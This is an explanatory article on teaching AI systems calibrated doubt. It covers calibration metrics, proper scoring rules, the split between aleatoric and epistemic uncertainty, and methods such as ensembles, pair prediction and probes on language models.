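# Teaching AI systems calibrated doubt about what they know and do not know

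## What would it mean for a machine to know how much it knows?

A system has calibrated doubt if its confidence matches how often it is right and it holds back when it has no grounds for confidence. A weather forecaster has it if rain falls on about 30 of every 100 days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain. A program that reads medical scans has it if its near-certain diagnoses are almost always correct and it sends doubtful scans to a doctor. The idea comes from meteorology and statistics, and weather forecasters were attaching numbers to their own reliability in the early twentieth century. AI researchers took it up because people now act on AI systems' answers that they cannot check individually.

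Part of the task is to compare a system's stated probabilities statistically with results and correct the difference. The harder part is dealing with gaps in knowledge that the system does not represent at all, because nothing inside it can then lower its confidence.

### Where a machine's confidence comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as the objects that a photograph might show. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters. For each category $k$ the network computes a score $z_k$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

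$$\hat p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The network's answer is the category with the largest probability, and that probability serves as its confidence.

A language model does the same thing with a much longer list. Its categories are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and it gives each one a probability of coming next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, give the probability of a whole answer $\mathbf{s}$ to a question $\mathbf{x}$ as the product over its tokens:

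$$\hat p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})=\prod_i \hat p(s_i\mid s_{<i},\mathbf{x})$$

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability that the model writes exactly that string, which differs from the probability that the string is true. A four-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 comes out at 66%, and a wordier version of the same fact comes out lower, though it is no less true. Researchers therefore also ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, count how often repeated answers agree, or train a small second program to estimate confidence from the network's internal activity. "Confidence" here means the probability a system gives that its answer is correct, whichever method produces the number. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025)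 reserves "uncertainty" for how much a model's confidence fluctuates over many trials, and notes that some writers use the two words interchangeably.

Training sets a network's parameters. An algorithm gives the network an example with a known answer, computes a penalty called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the right answer. Language models first learn this way to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Many then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a program or a person assigns each a reward, and the parameters shift to make higher-reward answers more likely. For mathematics and coding, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in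 *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such a reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or an admission of ignorance from a mistake.

### Calibration

In 1982 Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the textbook case of a calibrated forecaster: of the events to which he assigns 30%, 30% happen in the long run. For a classifier, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

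$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat Y$ is the answer, $Y$ the truth and $\hat P$ the confidence. Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 72 are right. Its accuracy there is 0.72, its confidence 0.90, and the gap of 0.18 is overconfidence.

To sum up a system's gaps in one number, researchers sort its answers into $M$ groups by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

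$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the group. If the system above also gave 300 answers at 60% confidence and got 62% of them right, its ECE would be $0.25\times0.18+0.75\times0.02=0.06$. This low average hides an 18-point gap in the answers a user would trust most. Guo and colleagues therefore also describe a maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst group, for high-risk uses. Neither measure detects errors that cancel within a group, such as overconfidence about one topic and underconfidence about another.

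Damani and colleagues note that once a model has answered, the objective chance that it is correct is 0 or 1. A probability assigned to the answer describes how likely it seems to a predictor with limited information and computing time. Judging whether such probabilities are accurate requires many answers, so calibration always depends on which answers are grouped together.

Whether a system is calibrated also depends on what counts as an answer. An agent is a language model that carries out long tasks by taking many steps with software tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration on single steps does not imply calibration over the whole task. A hypothetical agent takes ten steps in each task and gives each step a 90% chance of success. Over many tasks, 90% of its steps do succeed, so its confidence in the steps is perfectly calibrated.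 If failures are independent, all ten steps succeed in about 35% of tasks. If failures bunch together, so that a bad task goes wrong at every step, all ten succeed in 90% of tasks.

### Why the Brier score favours honesty

Once somebody keeps score, a forecaster has a reason to report whatever scores well. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau had watched this happen. In 1950 the verification of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, and one complaint was that forecasters could gain by "hedging", or playing the system, when they should have been studying the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that leaves nothing to gain from it. In the form now common for right-or-wrong answers it is

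$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-a_i)^2$$

where $q_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $a_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Take an answer whose true chance of being right is 0.6. A system that reports 0.9 has an expected loss of $0.6\times0.1^2+0.4\times0.9^2=0.33$. If it reports 0.6, the expected loss is $0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$. No other report does as well, because for a true chance $p$ and a report $q$ the expected loss works out as

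$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The reporter cannot change the term $p(1-p)$. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for reporting anything other than $p$, and it grows with the square of the difference between $q$ and $p$.

The squaring matters. If the penalty were just the distance between $q$ and $a$, then with a true chance of 0.6, an honest report would have an average penalty of 0.48, while a report of 100% would average only 0.40. A system trained on that penalty would learn to claim certainty whenever it thought it was more likely right than wrong.

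A proper scoring rule scores stated probabilities so that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score, as with the Brier score. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such rules became a general method for judging forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s. The logarithmic score, also called cross-entropy loss, is proper too. A wrong answer at 100% confidence gets a penalty of 1 under the Brier score but an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

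In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that neural networks trained with cross-entropy were often poorly calibrated, even though cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule. On a standard set of small images in 100 categories, a five-layer network of an old design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, whereas a 110-layer network of a newer design was more accurate but much too confident. Their proposed explanation is that reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss over the distribution from which the examples come, but a network trains on a finite set of them. Once a large network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and that higher confidence carries over to new images that it gets wrong. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause, and the result concerns image and document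 classifiers of that period. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence but does not guarantee that the learner arrives at accurate probabilities.

Human forecasters have been overconfident too. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the forecast probability was 80% or more.

### Calibration without discrimination

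A system that gives 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence does not help users decide which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same score. The system lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers above each confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and no separation gives 0.5, as with the system whose confidence is always 60%.

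The table compares it with two other invented systems that also get 60% of all questions right. These two get 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half right, and differ only in the confidence they assign to their answers.

| System | Confidence, easier half | Confidence, harder half | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Sorting, calibrated | 90% | 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
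| Sorting, overconfident | 99% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The overconfident system is a better starting point than the constant one, although the constant one ties for the best ECE and has a better Brier score. Anyone with the overconfident system's track record can replace 99% with 90% and 80% with 30%, which turns it into the system in the middle row. Relabelling like this can't help the constant system, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

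*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) splits the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the actual frequency, and a refinement score, the average variance of the outcomes that share a stated probability. Replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency of its outcomes can bring the calibration score to zero without changing the refinement score. A forecaster can also make this correction in real time, by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed on earlier occasions that got the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration score. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that are sure to be calibrated, whatever the weather does. Good calibration is therefore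 weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is the better test of an expert, and Brier had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are.

In real models too, a confidence measure can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, by reinforcement learning on questions that require combining several documents, and then measured its confidence in different ways. The average probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but was far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. A simple linear formula fitted to the model's internal activity had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55. A developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen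 the linear formula, which was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A constant forecast can still be the best one possible. If rain falls at random on half of all days, no forecaster can do better in the long run than saying 50% every day, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Whether a system should discriminate better depends on where its uncertainty comes from.

### Chance and ignorance

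Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two possible origins of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may put 50% on each answer to both questions. A dictionary settles the second question (the word means head), but for practical purposes no reference work settles the first. Aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coin, comes from chance in the outcome, and more knowledge of the process would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty, as with the word, comes from the system's own lack of knowledge, which more data or thought could reduce.

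A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome is random, because the forecaster lacks knowledge, or both. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example from weather forecasting: a forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or can have a best estimate of 20% that is unreliable for lack of data. A single probability does not show which situation the forecaster is in. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that a system that must decide at once should act on the probability wherever it comes from. But they point out that a system can often postpone the decision, refuse it, or collect more information, which helps only when the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

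The definitions become unclear when one asks what "reducible" means. A system that knows only the lengths of two kinds of object may be unable to tell them apart, yet separate them completely once it also learns their weights. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible only if the system cannot add a measurement. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, count seven schools of thought on the two terms and show that some contradict each other on toy problems. In one problem, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses: an event is certain to happen, or it is certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is the maximum possible if defined as disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. Another dispute concerns a learner that has to fit a curve but can only draw straight lines. One school calls its remaining error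 aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a more flexible learner would.

Whether uncertainty is reducible can depend on whether a system can ask questions. Liu and colleagues class the question "What is the capital of this country?", asked without context, as a case of aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model could not resolve it. Kirchhof and colleagues counter such reasoning by pointing out that a chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible. They conclude that the dichotomy does not suit language models that interact with people. Abbasli and colleagues keep it as an approximate lens, which seems more useful, provided one specifies whether the system is allowed to gather data, take a new measurement or ask a question. Using a system's outputs to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately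 is harder than defining them.

### Known and unknown unknowns

A system's lack of knowledge does less damage when its confidence reflects that lack. For example, two translation programs that have never encountered the word "kichwa" might have to choose between two possible meanings. One might give 50% to each, while the other gives 95% to "tail" because the word resembles something it has seen. Both have epistemic uncertainty in the sense that a dictionary would help them, but only the first program's answer gives the user a reason to check one.

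Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, made this difference the theme of a presidential address to the main American AI society. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) defines known unknowns as the "uncertain aspects of the world about which the computer can reason explicitly". For example, a diagnostic program may have a variable for each disease and each symptom, and probabilities connecting them. It cannot tell whether the patient has pneumonia, but it can give pneumonia a probability of 30% and raise or lower that number after a test result. Unknown unknowns are the aspects of the world that the system's models leave out. In the terms used here, both are gaps, but the system represents only the known unknowns, and its confidence falls there.

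Dietterich argues that every AI system has to act without a complete and correct model of the world, for two reasons. The first, an old observation in AI research, is that nobody can list all the conditions on which an action depends or all of its consequences. The second is that even if somebody could, a model of every aspect of the world would need an extremely large amount of training data to perform well, because a learning system's error rate grows with the complexity of its model and shrinks with the amount of data.

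Dietterich's later talk *AI in Open Worlds* (2024) describes four nested regions, from the innermost outward: the situations a task requires a system to handle, everything the system can represent, everything its designers know about, and everything that is possible. A conventional narrow system can represent no more than its task requires. A large language model can represent almost everything people know, though Dietterich adds that what it has learned may be unreliable. Its training text covers nearly everything that an insect classifier has never seen, so it will less often lack a concept altogether. But it can still assign high confidence to a false claim about something it represents well.

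### Three forms of unknown unknown

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test image classifiers. A network that was strong for its time wrongly labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%.

Two such mistakes do not prove the network miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated system should be wrong on 17 of every 100 answers it gives at 83% confidence. But good calibration can hide a problem when the errors have something in common. Suppose a medical system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 900 are right, but the 100 wrong ones are all of its answers about one drug. The system is perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 answers even though it is always wrong about that drug. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient wants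 to know how reliable the test is in her case, which an average over other patients does not tell her. Finding such clusters of errors takes a deliberate search, because the system's confidence does not reveal them.

A novel input comes from a different source or category than the training data. Dietterich's group had built a classifier that recognised 54 groups of freshwater insects, so that biologists could judge the health of a stream from a net full of specimens. It did well on test images of those 54 groups. Then the group considered using it on real samples, which also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier had divided the space of possible images into 54 regions, so it would classify every leaf as an insect. Leaves sometimes got low confidence, but not reliably enough for a confidence threshold to filter out novel objects well. When the threshold was set to make the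 two error rates equal, it rejected more than 20% of the insects from the 54 groups and accepted more than 20% of the novel objects. Better ways to detect novel inputs exist, but they all require something beyond the softmax.

An unmodelled possibility is a way the world could be that none of the system's hypotheses describes. Dietterich uses a traditional AI example, listing the conditions for a car to start. The list might include fuel, a charged battery and working components, but however long it gets, it can still omit the condition that there is no potato in the tail pipe.

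These three problems often occur together. A leaf in the insect sample is a novel input, its true description is missing from the list of 54, and if it looks enough like a stonefly, it also produces a confident error. But a system can have any one of these problems without the others. The ImageNet photographs came from the same collection as the network's training images, and the correct label was on its list, so those confident errors involved neither novelty nor a missing hypothesis. An elephant with wings would be a novel input, but Dietterich expects an image classifier to ignore the wings and correctly call it an elephant.

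A diagnostic program can miss the potato even when the symptom is familiar and the program isn't highly confident in any one cause. Suppose a driver reports that the engine won't start, a common symptom, and the program assigns 40% to the fuel, 35% to the battery and 25% to the starter motor. These add up to 100%, which leaves zero probability for the potato, the true cause. If a mechanic then tests the fuel and the battery and finds both in order, the rules of probability require the program to put 100% on the starter motor, its only remaining hypothesis.

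## Can a system tell ignorance from chance?

One coin is fair, and another was drawn unseen from a bag that holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. A forecaster should give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss of either coin. But the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the coin from the bag, because the coin from the bag lands the same way every time.

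| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Coin from the bag | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The uncertainty about the coin from the bag is epistemic, and a single toss removes it. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, and remains after any number of tosses. A probability for one toss cannot show this difference. A joint probability, meaning a probability for a combination of outcomes, can. If $\theta$ is the coin's own chance of landing heads, the forecaster's probability of one head is the average of $\theta$ over the coins it might be, and the probability of two heads is the average of $\theta^2$. Therefore

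$$P(\text{two heads})-P(\text{heads})^2=\mathbb E[\theta^2]-\mathbb E[\theta]^2=\text{Var}(\theta).$$

The result is 0 for the fair coin and 1/4 for the coin from the bag. It measures how much the forecaster has yet to learn about the coin.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters who both give tails a probability of 1/3. One thinks the coin is biased, and the other thinks its two sides are identical, with a 1/3 chance that both are tails. Their forecasts diverge as the number of tosses grows. For ten tails in a row, the first gives a probability of 1 in 59,049 and the second gives 1 in 3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) uses randomly generated classification problems to test how well neural networks make such joint forecasts, and clear differences among methods emerged once they had to predict ten outcomes together. An ordinary neural classifier's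 output corresponds to the forecast for a single toss. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) concludes that such networks do not distinguish real ambiguity from a shortage of data.

### Disagreement among models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to compare the predictions of many models. After training, an ordinary network has a single setting of its parameters, but many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. If those settings give different predictions for a new input, the training data are not enough to determine the answer.

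A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over parameter settings. It starts with a prior, the distribution chosen before training, and shifts probability toward settings that better predict the training data. To make a prediction, it averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random part each time. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting parameters.

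The next step is to split the uncertainty in the averaged prediction into two parts. The measure is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p_y\log p_y$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and, with logarithms to base 2, one bit when two outcomes are equally likely. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, write the standard decomposition as

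$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E[H(p)]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb E[H(p)]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

where $p$ is one model's prediction and $\bar p$ is the average of all of them. Suppose every member of an ensemble gives heads 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, so does each member's, and the epistemic part is zero. Now suppose half the members give heads 99% and the other half give it 1%. The average is still 50%, with one bit of entropy, but each member has only 0.08 bits. The remaining 0.92 bits count as epistemic.

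Training several large language models to compare them takes a lot of compute. Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet, a small network that attaches to a conventional one and takes an additional random input. Varying that input changes the prediction, and the size of the change is the estimate of ignorance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies the entropy decomposition to language models, using an approximation for the epistemic part that takes little compute.

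Another option is to compare models that different developers have already trained. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examines the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty scores from a single model. Among these, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A second model can therefore expose some confident errors that questioning the same model repeatedly would miss. The advantage was smaller when the single model was already unsure.

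### Mistakes that all the models share

Disagreement among models can't reveal a mistake they all make. *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates this with a curve that a network has to learn from data points. The curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the points have almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they are very noisy. A good estimator should therefore attribute uncertainty to ignorance on the left and to chance on the right.

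The members of a deep ensemble all smoothed over the oscillations on the left, because training methods that keep networks from fitting noise also favour simple curves. Since their errors were similar, their predictions hardly differed, and the epistemic estimate stayed low. The aleatoric estimate was too high, because each network estimates the noise from the distance between its curve and the points, which includes its own systematic error. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the curve is off by 0.5, the average squared distance between the points and the curve is $0.01+0.5^2=0.26$, so the network would estimate the noise variance at 26 times its true value.

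Jiménez and colleagues also found that ensembles miss part of the epistemic uncertainty that does show up as variation. The members start from different random points but train on the same data set, so their disagreement does not show how the prediction would have changed with other data from the same source. To measure that, the researchers drew 20 data sets and trained ten networks on each. Their predictions varied more than the ensemble's estimate implied. Other methods, including some Bayesian ones, also gave estimates that were too low. Ensembles whose members train on random resamples of the data are meant to capture the effect of changing the data, but they also underestimated the total variation.

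Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on reducible uncertainty, and checking separately for systematic error on data kept out of training. That seems right for any method that relies on disagreement between models. A high estimate is a reason for caution, but a low one may only mean that the models are wrong in the same way.

### Why a loss function cannot reward honest ignorance

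Perhaps a single network could learn to express its ignorance directly. Proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, so researchers looked for a loss that would similarly reward a network for outputting an honest second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible value of the true probability. For a coin of unknown bias, a flat distribution over all values from 0 to 1 would express complete ignorance, and a spike at 0.5 would express certainty that the coin is fair.

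Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, showed that the proposed losses do not work. The simplest one draws a value $\theta$ from the reported distribution $Q$, scores it with an ordinary loss such as the Brier score, and averages over all draws:

$$L_2(Q,y)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}\,[L_1(\theta,y)]$$

Under the Brier score, a flat distribution over the coin's chance of heads has an expected loss of 1/3 on any toss, while a spike at 0.5 has a loss of 1/4. Claiming certainty about that chance therefore gives a lower loss even before the first toss. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best report is a spike at exactly 0.7, with no allowance for the small sample. This happens because the ordinary loss is curved, so the loss at the average of several values is lower than the average of their losses.

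Developers therefore add a penalty, weighted by a number $\lambda$, for moving away from the flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues asked for two modest properties. The reported uncertainty should shrink on average as data accumulate, and the report should converge on the truth with unlimited data. They proved that the first property fails if $\lambda$ is too small and the second fails if it is too large.

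In simulations with a fair coin, the spread of the reported distribution could range from 0, for a spike, to 9.97, for a flat distribution. With $\lambda=0.00001$, the spread was 0 after ten tosses. With $\lambda=10$, it was 9.96 after ten tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000, when the observed frequency of heads was already within a fraction of a percentage point of the true probability. A coin with a 5% chance of heads gave nearly the same figures. The reported ignorance depended mostly on $\lambda$, which the developer had chosen. Lowering $\lambda$ as data accumulate would avoid the worst of this, but the developer would still be determining the reported uncertainty.

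In a second paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any other loss could succeed. They proved that none can within two broad classes, roughly those that push the learner towards spikes and those that push it towards flat distributions. They acknowledge that these classes do not cover every possible loss, so they write only that there "seems to be" no suitable one.

Suppose one forecaster believes that a coin is fair, and another believes that it came from the bag. Both expect heads half the time. If a loss depends only on the report and the result of one toss, any given report has the same expected loss for both forecasters, so a report that is best for one is also best for the other. Such a loss cannot make honesty the uniquely best policy for both.

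According to Bengs and colleagues, the difficulty is that testing a distribution over probabilities would require observed probabilities, and we observe only outcomes. They conclude that learning about one's own ignorance must be Bayesian, starting from a prior that influences how much ignorance the learner reports. But their argument assumes that each outcome is scored separately, and the coins can be distinguished by scoring two tosses of the same coin together.

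### Training a model to predict pairs

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues apply the coin example to medicine. Suppose a model gives many X-rays a 50% chance of showing a need for a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly over each one, or half may clearly show a need for a cast and half clearly not, with the model unable to tell which is which. If each scan has only one doctor's verdict, both cases produce half "cast" and half "no cast", and no amount of such data would distinguish them. Verdicts from two doctors working independently easily distinguish the cases, because the doctors would agree on half of the ambiguous scans but on all of the clear ones.

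Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this observation into a training method:

1. The developer collects two independent answers to each training question, for example from two people labelling the same image.
2. The model learns to predict both answers with the usual cross-entropy loss. It predicts the first from the question alone, and the second from the question together with the first answer.
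3. In use, the model proposes an answer $y$. A program then reads off two probabilities: $p_1$, the probability of $y$ given the question alone, and $p_2$, the probability that a second person would also answer $y$ if the first had done so.
4. The program computes the variance $V=p_1(p_2-p_1)$, which measures how much the model's prediction depends on having seen an answer.

The title refers to a student in an exam, who has no reason to copy a neighbour's answer if she already knows the subject. For both coins $p_1$ is 1/2. With the fair coin, one head does not change the forecast for the next toss, so $p_2$ is also 1/2 and $V$ is 0. With the coin from the bag, one head makes it certain that the next toss will be heads, so $p_2$ is 1 and $V$ is 1/4. Both values of $V$ match the earlier variances.

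Johnson and colleagues call the method's guarantee second-order calibration. In the X-ray example, the true probability for a scan is the share of all doctors who would recommend a cast. A calibrated model gives the average true probability among the scans it cannot distinguish. A second-order calibrated model also gives the correct variance of those probabilities. Johnson and colleagues proved that a model is second-order calibrated if and only if it is calibrated at predicting pairs, so the familiar tools for ordinary calibration can be used here too.

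For such a model, $V$ equals the average squared distance between the predicted and the true probability. This puts a limit on large errors:

$$P\!\left(|\text{predicted}-\text{true}|\ge\sqrt{V/\beta}\right)\le\beta$$

Suppose a model gives many coins a 50% chance of heads, with $V=0.0005$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, then $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ is 0.1, so at least 95% of those coins must have a true chance of heads between 40% and 60%. If the model answers only when the ratio $p_1/p_2$ is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones the true process would never give. Both guarantees hold on average over many questions and assume that the model is calibrated on pairs. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired answers can correct for imperfect calibration by widening the intervals.

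Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The model had to predict what share of people chose each of ten categories and how far off that prediction would be. In a harder version, the researchers added categories and scrambled the centre of each image. The table gives each method's predicted and actual average squared error, summed over categories. The "distance-aware" network is designed to be more uncertain about inputs farther from the training data.

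| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted error, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Distance-aware network | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ordinary network, with pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Distance-aware network, with pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

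The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its predicted error did not change, which is consistent with its models sharing the same mistakes. Pair prediction can detect such mistakes because the second answer comes from the world rather than from another copy of the model. The cleanest comparison is between the two distance-aware networks, which were equally accurate at naming the objects. Only the one that learned from pairs predicted its error well.

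In a second experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of $\pi$", for which any true statement about the digit was a good answer. Sentence probability is a poor guide to what the model knows here, because it is low whenever there are many good ways to reply. For digit 2506, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" had a probability of about 0.8%. This rose to about 3.2% once the model had seen the same sentence as a first answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.25, which marks the statement as a probable guess. Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit implied by the ratio. Filtering by the ratio also worked at least as well as filtering by sentence probability or by agreement among sampled answers. However, some ratios exceeded 1,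 which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed sentences had ratios of 10,000 or more.

The third test concerned actions in a simple computer game, where an agent can take a shortcut across a frozen lake. Part of the ice is unsafe, and its position changes from game to game. The model learned from pairs of routes by experts who always knew where the unsafe ice was, but the model could see it only half the time. If it simply imitated the experts, it would cross at random when it couldn't see the unsafe ice. With a filter that required the ratio to be within 0.05 of 1, it crossed when it could see the unsafe ice and walked around the lake when it couldn't. The experts' routes contained no mistakes, so the model had no examples of unsafe crossings to learn from.

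Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues later extended the method from pairs to any number $k$ of answers per question. Using more answers gives more information about how the true probabilities are distributed, though two are enough to separate ignorance from chance if the measure is the Brier score instead of entropy. Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, extended the method to numerical predictions. They trained a network on wind-tunnel measurements of a wing section at four air speeds, then tested it at a speed lower than all four. Accuracy fell and the estimate of ignorance rose more than tenfold on average, although it varied a lot between runs.

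In recordings of drone propellers, the estimate rose by 139% when the network had not been trained on two-bladed propellers, the smallest in the set. It rose by only 49% when the missing type had three blades, which placed it between types the network had been trained on. These are sensible responses to novel inputs, but Foglia and colleagues stress that the theorems do not guarantee them. The theorems require calibration, and a network may lose calibration on inputs unlike its training data.

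### When every question has one answer

Pair prediction needs training data with two independent answers to the same question. Scientists often repeat measurements, and a developer can pay several people to label an image. But a patient's illness takes only one course, and most passages in a language model's training text occur once, with one continuation. Foglia and colleagues proved that using the same answer twice does not help, because the model then learns only its total uncertainty. In the coin example, the "second toss" would always copy the first, so $p_2$ would be 1 and $V$ would be 1/4 for the fair coin too.

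Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for the smaller data sets that developers use to fine-tune a model. Developers can also get paired answers from a larger model, which can answer the same question as many times as needed. A small model trained on those answers can then learn to detect where its knowledge falls short of the larger model's.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. The phrase "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one right continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next word lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many reasonable continuations, and even a perfect model would spread its probability over them. To label the two kinds of uncertainty automatically, the researchers took Wikipedia articles written after the models'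 training and found places where a small model was uncertain about the next word. If a much larger model was nearly certain of that word, they classed the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was similarly uncertain, they classed it as aleatoric.

They then checked whether the small model's internal activity already contained this information. The small and large models were versions of LLaMA, released by Meta in 2023, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. A linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's internal values, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.93. The small model's entropy reached only 0.54 on the same words, because the researchers had chosen words for which it fell within a narrow range. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia but still scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on a question-and-answer site. So the small model's activity carried information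 about the source of its uncertainty that its output probabilities did not show.

The task was easier than real use would be, because the researchers had left out cases where the larger model was moderately uncertain. When they included those cases, the probe's accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

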